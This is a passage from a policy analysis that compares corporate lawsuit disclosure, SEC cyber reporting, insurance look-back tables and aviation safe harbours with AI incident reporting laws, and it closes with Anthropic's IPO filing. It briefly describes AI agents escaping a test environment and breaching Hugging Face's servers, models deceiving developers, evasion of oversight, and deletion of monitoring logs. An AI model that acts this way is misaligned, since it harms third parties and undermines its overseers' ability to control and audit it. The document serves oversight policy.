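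Court data count against the first reason, since the share of suits that companies disclosed fell after 2011. But the improvement FASB saw may have been real, because Billings and colleagues left financial companies out of their sample. Accounting Today mentions SEC letters to the finance chiefs of financial companies as one source of the improvement, so banks may have improved while other companies got worse.

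### Does publishing an estimate raise the price of a settlement?

Opponents mainly argued that plaintiffs would treat a disclosed estimate as the lowest settlement they should accept. "Who's going to settle for less?" asked a critic in Treasury & Risk's *Protesters Pen Comments on Amending FAS 5* (2008).

Suppose a plaintiff would accept $20 million and the company would pay up to $50 million to end the case. Neither knows the other's limit, and they settle near the middle, at $35 million. If the company has published an estimate of $50 million, the plaintiff will hold out for something close to that. The shareholders, whom the disclosure was meant to help, could lose up to $15 million as a result. The problem would recur every quarter. Bill Ide, who led the American Bar Association's response, told CCBJ, a journal for company lawyers, that a company updating its estimate would be "negotiating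 against itself".

A published estimate could also lower the settlement if the plaintiff had expected the company to pay $80 million. But a company can already tell a plaintiff privately that $80 million is too much. A duty to publish therefore matters most when the plaintiff has guessed too low, and in those cases the company is worse off.

This argument is plausible, but there seems to be no study that isolates the effect of a published estimate on a settlement. The closest evidence is DeVides and Hwang's finding that gloomier notes precede larger settlements, but companies with worse cases would write gloomier notes anyway. Opponents called the 2008 draft "a solution in search of a problem" and asked FASB for evidence that the old rule was failing, though they had no better evidence for their own central claim.

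The argument also applies to only two of the disclosures FASB proposed, the accrual and the estimated range. The plaintiff already knows the sum it has claimed and what its own expert witnesses have said, and the 2010 draft required details of insurance only where the plaintiff or a regulator could obtain them anyway. ASC 450 already requires the range unless the company cannot estimate it, so companies that opposed publishing it were partly objecting to the existing rule. Their case was strongest against publishing the accrual for a single suit, because the plaintiff would then nearly know what the company expects to pay.

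Investors replied that companies could publish totals instead. If a company expects to pay $300 million across 30 suits of similar size, investors learn most of what they need to value the shares, but each plaintiff learns little about its own case. As Ide pointed out, though, if $250 million of that total is for one class action, the plaintiffs in that case can work out roughly what the company expects to pay them. Billings and colleagues found that 75 percent of companies had five or fewer federal suits pending in a given year, so a total would often cover too few suits to hide any of them.

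The CFA Institute worried about the opposite problem, that companies would combine so many suits that investors could learn nothing from the total. Reed Smith (2012) reports that some companies did turn to totals when the SEC pressed them for estimates under the old rule. The totals probably helped investors in companies with many suits, but were much less useful to investors worried about one case.

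### Privilege and bad forecasts

A company's estimate of a lawsuit usually comes from its lawyers. Ide feared that plaintiffs would treat publishing the estimate as a waiver of privilege and demand the legal advice behind it. Auditors would also want to test the estimate and press the lawyers for more information than their treaty with the auditors allows.

The 2010 draft reduced this danger by limiting its general demand for further information to unprivileged material. Disclosure to auditors remained a problem, but auditors already have to check accruals under ASC 450. The privilege argument is therefore at least as strong a reason for Young's proposed law, which would protect what companies tell their auditors, as for telling investors less.

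Ide also argued that neither side in a US lawsuit can forecast the result until a judge or jury has ruled, so estimates would swing from quarter to quarter and investors could sue over each one that proved wrong. This argument has some support, since Chen and colleagues found that most companies' claims that a case was minor were no better than assuming every case was minor. But courts decide few of these suits. In the 2021 sample, 38 percent ended in a settlement, 9 percent in a win for the company and 3 percent in a loss. A company must agree to any settlement, so its managers should be better at forecasting what they will pay in one than what a jury would award.

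The 2008 draft was weakest here because it would have given investors a figure chosen by the plaintiff. Gary Kabureck, Xerox's chief accounting officer, told FASB that plaintiffs often exaggerate their claims and that most readers wouldn't know what to do with the number. In FASB's patent example, where the company expects to lose at most $35 million, an investor who relied on the amount claimed would be further off than one who assumed no loss.

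### Do long lists hide what matters?

John Huber, a former SEC official, told the March 2009 meeting about a U.S. Steel document with 12 pages of legal claims. Few companies have enough claims to fill 12 pages. Most have only a handful of federal suits pending, as the figure above shows, and even a company at the 99th percentile has 163. A few have far more, such as Johnson & Johnson, which had 41,958 personal injury cases pending in 2016.

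However, Fanning's experiment suggests that even a short list of lawsuits can mislead. She gave 150 people, mostly MBA students, the accounts of an invented drug company and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, the risk of a material loss from the lawsuits in its notes. Some saw one suit with a "reasonably possible" loss. Others saw the same suit and three more whose chance of loss was "slightly more than remote".

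Adding suits cannot lower the chance that at least one will go badly. If the main suit had a 55 percent chance of a material loss and each of the others 15 percent, the chance of at least one material loss would be about 72 percent, assuming the suits were independent. But among participants with no stake in the company, the average rating fell from 6.73 to 5.54 when the minor suits were added. Fanning's explanation is that people judge a list by how closely it resembles the cases they remember as serious, and minor suits weaken the resemblance.

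This result is fairly fragile. It comes from groups of 19 and 18 people, and it reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only because Fanning predicted the direction of the change. Participants who would earn more if the company did well barely changed their ratings when the minor suits appeared, and neither did those who would earn more if it did badly.

Another version of the note had a larger effect. It contained the same four suits, but the company stressed how often people sue drug makers and how low the disclosure threshold was, removed the labels that separated the suits, and put the serious one in the middle. Participants betting against the company rated the risk at 4.76 with this version, down from 7.43 when the company presented the suits plainly. Their rating was then about the same as that of participants betting on the company. The published study, *Unintended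 consequences of lowering disclosure thresholds* (Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey, 2015), reported both effects.

Professional analysts might do better than students, but small investors read these notes too. Billings and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of letters to the SEC in which investors generally said that immaterial detail about risk did not burden them. Fanning's participants may not have felt burdened either. The overload argument is therefore stronger than the lawyers made it, because a company using minor cases to make a serious one look minor is a greater danger than readers giving up. This is a reason not to let companies arrange the list as they like, which neither draft prevented.

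### Confidential reports under the AI laws

Developers can raise similar objections to reporting AI incidents. A report might reveal trade secrets, help an attacker, incriminate the developer, or give officials more than they have time to read. California and New York dealt with the first three mainly by keeping the reports confidential and publishing only anonymised annual summaries.

The trade secrets objection resembles the argument about prejudice. Confidentiality answers it almost completely, unless a report leaks, but such a broad remedy isn't necessary. California's report is short, and a developer can say that its model broke into another company's servers without explaining how it trained the model. Officials could remove the occasional sensitive passage before publishing the rest.

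Security is a better reason for secrecy, and it has no real equivalent in lawsuits. A detailed account of how a group of AI agents escaped a test environment could help others do the same and harm people with no part in the dispute. The danger fades once the developer and anyone else affected have fixed the weakness, which is why software companies commonly hold back details of a flaw until a fix is available. The state laws, however, exempt reports from public records requests whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, published a long account of it, which suggests that the victim, at least, thought much of the detail was safe to publish.

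Confidentiality does less to address concerns about self-incrimination. In US law, the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects individuals, not companies, so a company's practical worry is that its report will become evidence. An exemption from public records law keeps journalists and competitors from getting the state's copy, but it does not by itself stop a court or the FTC from demanding the developer's copy.

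The wording of the California law makes this worse. A developer reporting that a model deceived it has to explain why the incident qualifies, which means writing that the deception "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. That statement would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Most of an incident report is factual, and Young thought companies could safely disclose facts, but this statement is a judgement about risk, like the predictions that companies fought to keep out of their accounts. A developer in a borderline case therefore has another reason to decide that the increase was not material.

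The narrow definition of a critical safety incident limits the number of reports, probably too much, while confidentiality does nothing to limit it. The bill in Congress that would cover attempts to evade human oversight, even harmless ones, could bring in far more reports. Officials can handle a large number of reports better than investors can, because they receive them one at a time and can ask questions about the serious ones.

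Fanning's result might matter for the annual summary. Legislators will read one document covering everything the state has reviewed, and if it describes 60 minor events and one grave one, they may be less worried than if they had read about the grave one alone. Anonymity also makes the grave event harder to describe, for the reason Ide gave about class actions. There are only a few frontier developers, and an incident in which a model killed someone would probably be in the news. A clear description would reveal which company it was, so officials who took the promise of anonymity seriously would have to be vaguest about the most important incident.

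An incident that a developer reports to New York in January 2027 may not appear in any public document until 2028, and then without the developer's name. A hospital choosing between two models therefore won't be able to find out which has had more incidents. Other developers can't check their own systems for the fault that caused the incident unless officials or the developer that reported it warn them. Investors who read a vague note about a lawsuit at least know that the company has been sued, and they can find out from the docket who sued it. The objections about trade secrets and security justify withholding some of what an incident report contains, but not the fact that a named developer had an incident of a given kind.

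## Which disclosure designs have made reports more timely

FASB's drafts mainly concerned what a company should publish. Regulators have also changed how soon companies must report, what triggers the deadline, whom they protect for reporting, and who else has to report. There is good evidence that a short deadline speeds up reports when it runs from an event that outsiders can date. Evidence on the other designs mostly covers how many reports arrive, and seldom how soon.

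### Four business days from the event

US listed companies use the SEC's Form 8-K to announce important events between quarterly reports. Until August 2004 they had between five and 15 days to file, depending on the event. The SEC then cut the deadline to four business days after most events, such as the signing of a major contract or the departure of a director. It also added ten events to the form, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Form 8-K*.

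Companies had often missed even the longer deadlines. Carter and Soo (1999) found that more than 26 percent of current reports were late, and more than 30 percent of those with bad news. Lerman and Livnat (2008) found in *The New Form 8-K Disclosures* that most companies met the new deadline of four business days. An event that a company could once withhold for 15 calendar days therefore usually became public within six.

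These findings don't prove that a smaller share of reports came in late, since "most" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent. But even a report filed a week after the new deadline could beat the old 15-day one. Current reports rose from 77,500 in the year before the change to 111,600 in the year to July 2006, according to Compliance Week. Much of that 44 percent increase came from the added events, which accounted for over half of the filings in Lerman and Livnat's study.

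The filings were also useful to investors. Lerman and Livnat found unusually heavy trading and large price swings around both the event and the filing, so the filing still contained news. Later research on the same change found that share prices then incorporated information more efficiently, especially at companies whose mandatory filings had increased most.

The rule probably worked because outsiders can usually date a signed contract or a resignation, which makes a late report easy to spot. For seven of the new items, several of which depend on a quick judgement by managers, the SEC gave companies that filed late limited protection from fraud claims under Rule 10b-5. This protection made a short deadline easier to accept, but it weakened the deadline where managers had the most room to delay.

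### Four business days from the company's decision

In 2023 the SEC applied the same four-day period to cyberattacks, but with a different starting point. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident" (quoted by Gibson Dunn).

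Suppose a company finds an intruder in its systems on a Monday. If it decides that day that the incident is material, its report is due on Friday. If it decides this three weeks later, the report is due 25 days after the discovery. If it decides that the incident is immaterial, the company never has to report it.

In the first year, companies filed sooner than this wording required. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the 26 companies that had used Item 1.05, found that the median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, without using extra time to decide. The average was 7.88 business days because a few companies took much longer. Debevoise (2024) had put the average at 5.45 days after the rule's first 100 days, so later filers seem to have been slower.

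The figures cover only companies that reported under Item 1.05, so they leave out any company that investigated for three months and then decided the incident was immaterial. There also seems to be no study comparing the delay before and after the rule took effect.

Many of the early filers had not decided that their incident was material. Only seven of the 26 companies identified a material impact in their first report, and two more did so in an amendment. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, reported an attack while stating that it did not yet know the full impact. In May 2024 the director of the SEC division that reviews filings asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material, and to use another heading, such as Item 8.01 ("other events"), for anything else they chose to disclose. Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no deadline. The monthly rates below are calculated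 from Debevoise's counts.

| Heading | Up to the May 2024 statement | From the statement to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05, compulsory if material | 17 companies (3.3 a month) | 9 companies (1.2 a month) |
| Item 8.01, voluntary | 6 companies (1.3 a month) | 28 companies (3.8 a month) |

The total number of companies disclosing attacks hardly changed, at about five a month, so companies were still reporting them but had moved the reports to Item 8.01. Under that item, a company doesn't have to describe the incident's scope or likely effects, or update the report when it learns more. Half of the companies that used Item 1.05 filed at least one amendment.

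SEC staff also discouraged some early reports under Item 1.05, the compulsory heading. In July 2024 the telephone company AT&T used this heading to report that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all of its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the theft would materially affect its finances. Staff asked why it had used Item 1.05 before deciding whether the theft was material, and later rejected its argument that an incident could be material without any material impact to disclose. A company reading that exchange would learn to decide whether an incident is material before reporting it.

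By May 2026, 29 companies had used Item 1.05 and 50 had used Item 8.01, according to ComplianceHub's (2026) summary of an updated count by Debevoise. If the counts are comparable, only three more companies used Item 1.05, the compulsory heading, in the 15 months after Debevoise's first review. Listed companies suffered more than three serious cyberattacks in that time, though some may have been immaterial to very large businesses. The SEC had not yet brought a case for a late Item 1.05 report.

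A fast report can also be wrong. Flagstar, a bank, disclosed an attack under Item 8.01 on 25 January 2021 and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, account numbers and other data. Flagstar corrected the report two weeks later, and in December 2024 it agreed to pay $3.5 million. The SEC also found that the bank had no guidance on which staff should judge materiality or how they should record their reasoning.

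In May 2025 five financial trade groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, the cyber rule (DLA Piper (2025), *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*). In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, invited comments on its wider disclosure rules, aiming to avoid immaterial disclosure (Atkins (2026), *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). The same five groups replied in April by asking the SEC to rescind the cyber requirements, or to narrow them and protect companies that make forward-looking statements about an attack (Gharia (2026), *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) adds that any change should also apply to the parallel rules for foreign companies.

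None of this seems to have changed the rule yet. The SEC had not rolled it back by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC*. The commission's next large proposal on company disclosure, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), published in November, does not list the annual cybersecurity item among the Regulation S-K items it would amend.

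The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set short deadlines, but developers must report a model's deception only if they judge that catastrophic risk has "materially increased". Experience with Item 1.05 suggests that shortening such a deadline, for example from 15 days to 72 hours, would have little effect on incidents that developers judge to be below that threshold.

### Events that more than one person can see

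Many reporting laws avoid the judgement about materiality by naming an event that must be reported. Data breach laws apply when someone gets hold of certain kinds of personal data. Airlines have to report certain accidents and collisions, and makers of medical devices have to report malfunctions. The company may still argue about whether the event happened, but it doesn't have to predict a court's verdict or an investor's reaction.

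Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed published research on incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted each industry's reporting systems by seven features, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens to a report afterwards. They did not measure how quickly reports arrived, and most of the research they cite counts reports or measures harm.

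The best evidence on breach laws is a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Wei and Heim suggest that the laws may have deterred unsafe practices. Faster warnings could also have helped, because people who know that a thief has their data can freeze their accounts, but the number of complaints doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

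Kesari also found that companies exploited a gap in some of the laws. Several states exempted encrypted data, which makes sense if the thief cannot read it, but companies then left out breaches in which the thief had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell 13.1 percent in states that closed the gap. A law that requires companies to report a specific event therefore still needs careful drafting, but lawmakers can find a gap like this one and close it by adding a sentence. Correcting a company's private estimate that a loss is only "reasonably possible" would be much harder.

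In car safety, by contrast, when the rules of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One of them later recalled its vehicles over the problem it had disputed. A company's own staff have to conclude that a problem is a "safety-related defect", and GM's accountants waited 19 months for its engineers to pass on such a conclusion.

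Rules that name a reportable event do seem to produce many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers file 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires them to. However, there seems to be no study of whether delays became shorter after breach, device or accident reporting became mandatory.

For AI, the reportable event could be a model using a computer outside its test environment without the owner's permission, someone or something copying model weights to an unapproved location, or the deletion or alteration of monitoring logs. Engineers could often tell from records within days whether one of these had happened. Under a rule based on the first event, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach once it knew that the agents were its own, whatever it thought about the risk of a catastrophe.

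Reporting rules risk producing too many reports. If an agent opens one web page it was not supposed to, that might technically be unauthorised access, and a large developer could have thousands of such events a day. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a paper on adverse event reporting for AI, warn that broad or ambiguous duties can backfire by discouraging participation or flooding officials with poor data. They recommend compulsory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. For instance, a law could cover unauthorised access only when the model used stolen credentials or exploited a security flaw.

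### Publishing old estimates beside the outcome

Like a company facing a lawsuit, an insurer must estimate losses before they are settled, but it does so for thousands of claims. A driver it insures may injure someone in December 2020, and the claim may take three years to settle. At the end of 2020 the insurer must estimate the total cost of that year's accidents, and it revises the estimate every year as it learns more about the claims. US insurers publish these successive estimates side by side. The table shows what an invented insurer would have published by the end of 2025, in millions of dollars.

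| Year of accidents | First estimate | One year later | Two years later | Three years later, all claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 109 | 116 | 121 |
| 2021 | 110 | 117 | 127 | 132 |
| 2022 | 105 | 116 | 121 | 126 |
| 2023 | 120 | 130 | 139 | – |
| 2024 | 125 | 135 | – | – |
| 2025 | 130 | – | – | – |

The insurer first estimated that it would pay $315 million for 2020 to 2022, and it ended up paying $379 million, 20 percent more. If its $130 million estimate for 2025 is too low by the same percentage, it will pay about $156 million.

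All 12 revisions in the table were increases. If the insurer's estimates were its honest middle guesses, a revision would be about as likely to go down as up, and 12 increases in a row would happen about once in 4,000 times. The real odds are less extreme, because a single cause, such as a jump in the price of car repairs, could raise the estimates in several rows at once. But the insurer would have to explain that cause, and it couldn't give the same explanation every year.

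If an insurer delays recording a loss, the loss appears in later columns of the table, next to the year in which the insurer should have recorded it. That ought to encourage earlier estimates. The effect is hard to test because all US insurers have published such tables for decades, so there is no similar group without them for comparison.

The tables also avoid the main objection to FASB's drafts, that a published estimate would help the plaintiff. Each estimate covers thousands of claims, so an injured driver can't use the table to learn what the insurer expects to pay on their claim. A company with two lawsuits could not hide its estimates in a total like this, but it could wait until a case is over and then publish what it had told investors at each stage. The entry for each material payment would give the date of the suit, the date of the first warning, the first published range and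 the final cost. This would be much less likely to hurt the defendant than an estimate published during the case, unless similar cases were still open.

The table for lawsuits should use the range as well as the accrual. ASC 450 often has companies accrue the bottom of the range, so their accruals would look too low even if their managers were honest.

AI developers could not copy the insurers directly, because developers have too few catastrophes to compare with their forecasts. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year will nearly always have a clean record, and so will a model ten times as dangerous. But developers have many smaller incidents, which they sort by severity, and a look-back table could show each incident's first and final classifications. If a developer called 40 incidents "minor" and later raised 12 of them to "serious", but never lowered one from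 "serious" to "minor", its first judgements are probably too optimistic, and officials would have reason to ask about the incidents it still calls minor.

### Protecting people who report early

Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff in the US have been able to report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has NASA run the system because NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. FAA policy also rewards speed, because a pilot who breaks a rule by accident must generally have filed a report within ten days to avoid a penalty.

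The scheme has received more than two million reports, and researchers cited by Wei and Heim credit it with finding hazards that no other source revealed. Wei and Heim attribute its success to the legal protection and to the FAA's choice to involve the industry early in the design.

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential scheme for reporting close calls, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. The count treats large and small companies alike, so it may understate how many workers the scheme covered. Even so, nearly the same design with the same operator did far worse on the railways, so confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough without the companies' support.

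Support may be hard to get from AI developers. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also note that the industry has almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

People seem to care about legal protection. Wei and Heim (2026), in the shorter published version of their study, cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not make the reports available to plaintiffs. Survey answers are weak evidence of behavior, and neither this survey nor the comparison between aviation and rail measures whether people with legal protection report sooner.

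Aviation's scheme protects individuals, whereas a safe harbour for AI developers would protect companies, which can weigh the protection against the chance of being caught. In the earlier illustration, reporting an incident costs a developer $30 million, while exposure after silence costs $200 million. Suppose a safe harbour halves the cost of reporting to $15 million. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, silence costs $20 million on average, so the safe harbour makes reporting cheaper than silence. If the chance is 1 percent, silence costs only $2 million on average, and the developer will still say nothing. A safe harbour would therefore also need a way to raise the chance of detection.

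A safe harbour meant to speed up reporting should also have a deadline. The SEC's 2004 protection applied to companies that filed late, which may have been fair but gave them no reason to hurry. A state could instead protect only developers that report within a fixed time, just as the FAA protects only people who report within ten days.

### Making someone else report

Giving other people a duty to report, or at least somewhere to do so, also raises the chance of detection. US hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies. In an emergency department study that Wei and Heim cite, healthcare staff identified new incidents most often, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also identified some.

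The fullest data are on aircraft collisions with birds and other animals. A 2015 study by Dolbeer estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 percent of these collisions. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had filed. It helps that a bird strike is easy to recognise and that nobody is likely to be blamed for one.

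Consumers are less reliable reporters. In a European Commission poll, people who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent, and a government agency 10 percent. California's portal for the public will probably miss most of the problems users notice unless companies that sell AI services have to pass on the complaints they receive.

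No study seems to have tested whether a second reporter makes the first one faster. The lawsuit data suggest that it does, since companies were more likely to disclose a suit that another party had disclosed. The effect would also follow from the illustration above, in which reporting becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of exposure passes 15 percent. Requiring hacked companies to tell the state within days could push that chance well above 15 percent for any incident with an outside victim.

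However, too many separate reporting duties can make the information less useful. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and Wei and Heim argue that this makes the data difficult to combine. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center instead takes reports of spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and passes each to the right agency.

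### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI published its brief on AI incident reporting in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach became public. Only one of the brief's seven recommendations, on safe harbours, is directly about early reporting. The others concern which incidents developers must report and what should happen afterwards.

| GovAI's recommendation | What experience elsewhere suggests |
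|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Supports collecting them, but mostly through voluntary schemes |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Nearly silent |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Supports it |
| Require more reliable attribution of AI agents | Shows the need, silent on the remedy |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Supports it |
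| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Mixed, which favours a pilot |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share lessons | Supports it |

Near misses are valuable because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. An AI regulator that waits for deaths or $1 billion in damage misses most of the evidence. Most near-miss schemes are voluntary, and Wei and Heim report a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses. GovAI wants to add near misses to the compulsory regimes, contrary to usual practice and the advice of Gailmard and colleagues.

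There is still a case for GovAI's position. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, many of their near misses have no outside witness, and the railway scheme shows how a voluntary system can fail when companies choose not to join. A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to report a short list of near misses, each defined by an event in their logs. The state would punish a developer only for hiding a near miss.

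Other industries offer only a loose parallel for incidents inside a developer's own systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel cycle facilities and research reactors, so regulators have not always limited reporting to commercial operation. But this is weak evidence of how promptly a company will report something only its own staff have seen. Staff could report it, but research on other workplaces finds that people fear retaliation even under anonymous schemes. In a team of 12 engineers, a detailed anonymous report may still identify its author.

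The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, is the best precedent for independent investigation. It cannot regulate the companies it investigates, and it lets outside experts and interested parties take part. Companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to the findings. This is evidence that such a body can get cooperation and explain accidents, but not that it gets companies to report them sooner. An investigator also can't investigate an incident it hasn't heard of.

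Identifying the attacker is a problem even in ordinary hacking. Only six of the 26 companies in Debevoise's first-year review identified the suspected attacker, by name or by type, and one that had blamed a foreign state later corrected this to a criminal group. Hugging Face likewise did not know whose agents had attacked it. If hacked companies are to serve as outside reporters, they need a way to tell which developer's model was responsible. None of the nine industries has had to trace autonomous software to its maker, so we can't learn from their experience which method would work.

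The evidence for requiring developers to preserve data is less obvious but quite strong. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies may deliberately keep fewer incident reports and documents if they fear these will end up in court. A duty to report could therefore leave officials with less to examine, unless the law also requires developers to keep specific records. Developers should have to preserve the model's logs, and the Flagstar case suggests that they should also record who decided that an incident was not reportable, when, and why. The SEC's strongest cases on lawsuit disclosure depended on dated records of what managers knew.

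Safe harbours succeeded in aviation but achieved little on the railways, so GovAI is right to ask for a pilot first. A useful pilot would measure how many days pass between detection and report, with and without the protection. Studies of the older schemes do not seem to have measured this.

Some companies left the railway scheme because they saw no results, which also supports GovAI's last recommendation. Aviation's scheme regularly sends information about hazards back to the industry. AI regulators will find this harder at first, because researchers have not agreed on how to investigate or classify AI incidents, so a developer's early plans to fix a failure may be guesswork. Regulators can at least avoid the fragmentation of US cyber reporting. California, New York, Illinois and the EU already have different recipients for similar reports, and lessons from one will not reach developers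 elsewhere unless the authorities agree on a common format and are free to share them.

GovAI's recommendations may also conflict with one another. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely combine learning with punishment, because people who expect a fine have a reason not to report. Aviation separates the two by using different bodies. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, which can penalise them, while staff report mistakes to NASA, which cannot, and the safety board investigates without regulating anyone. In California, Cal OES receives the reports and the attorney general can seek penalties. If California added near misses and safe harbours, developers would have to trust that a candid report to one part of the state would not reach another. They could more easily trust a separate body that had no power to fine and was legally barred from passing reports to prosecutors.

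## Which AI harms reach the accounts and which do not

ASC 450 requires an AI developer that publishes accounts under US rules to treat a lawsuit over its chatbot as a drug company treats a lawsuit over its pills, so investors already learn of some AI harms without any new law. But the standard covers only losses the company itself may have to pay, and many AI incidents cost the developer nothing.

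Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good test case because it recently had to publish its accounts. It made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October 2026 and first sold shares to the public in November. Companies file an S-1 with the SEC before such a sale, and it must include audited accounts, material lawsuits and a list of risks.

### The authors' settlement

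On 5 September 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco was asked to approve a settlement between Anthropic and authors who had sued it for downloading millions of pirated books. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reported that the company would pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest. The judge had set the trial for December.

When Anthropic settled, the loss was probable and its amount was known, so ASC 450 required an accrual. Because the downloading that created the liability happened before the authors sued, the charge belonged in the accounts for the first half of 2025 if Anthropic had not issued them by then, and otherwise in the third quarter. Waiting for court approval would have been wrong, since the SEC had already penalised Healthcare Services Group for not recording a loss until a court approved the settlement. The judge gave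 final approval only on 20 July 2026, according to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

Before the settlement, the loss would have been much harder to estimate. US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant has wilfully infringed. For an illustrative half a million books, the range runs from $375 million to $75 billion. A company with no best estimate in that range accrues the minimum, $375 million, which is a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Investors would have learned little from the full range except that the company might not survive a trial.

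The public could see none of this in Anthropic's accounts, because the company was private and did not have to publish them. People learned of the settlement from the court filing, more than 13 months before the S-1 came out. The filing gave them the kind of information that this report's earlier sections expect to find in the notes to the accounts.

By the time Anthropic listed, little about the loss was still uncertain, so it was an ordinary debt and no longer a loss contingency. Anthropic paid one instalment of $450 million on 19 August 2026, and the last $450 million was due by September 2027 or 30 days after a qualifying funding event, according to AllMind's investor research page *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The listing raised $81.3 billion and made that last instalment due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*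 (2026).

Investors buying the shares needed ASC 450 more for the suits that were still open. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* (Music Business Worldwide) reports that music publishers have sued Anthropic twice and believe the second suit may be the largest non-class-action copyright case in the US. In the S-1, Anthropic states that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training AI models, as quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

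That statement is accurate, but it doesn't classify losses from the suits as probable, reasonably possible or remote. ASC 450 directs managers to consider their company's experience, and a company that has just paid $1.5 billion in a related case would struggle to call the next loss remote. It would therefore have to disclose any material suit of this kind and either estimate the range of possible loss or state that it cannot.

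The settlement also makes the second option harder to defend. Entangled Text puts the first payments to authors at about $2,204 a book, roughly 70 percent of each award, so a full award is about $3,150. The publishers' first suit covers around 500 works, so it would cost about $1.6 million at that rate and $75 million at the legal maximum for statutory damages.

Neither sum matters much to Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a blogger who follows AI. The auditors' rule of thumb, 0.5 percent of assets, puts the threshold for a material loss at about $655 million. Companies may also leave damages claims below 10 percent of current assets out of the legal proceedings section. If most of Anthropic's cash counts as current, that threshold is about $13 billion, and a new claim the size of the authors'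 settlement would fall below it. A small claim can still be material if it threatens an important product, but a developer can leave out more harm as it grows richer.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows another gap. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. According to a Fortune article, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. As the plaintiff, Anthropic stands to lose customers rather than pay damages, so it has no liability to accrue, and the loss would appear in its accounts only as lower revenue.

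### What the risk section admits

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing cover risks. The SEC penalised Mylan partly for writing that something "may" happen when it already had, so it matters whether such warnings describe events as possible or as having already happened.

Anthropic does better than Mylan here. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also discloses that people have used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which relayed a Reuters report on the prospectus in late September.

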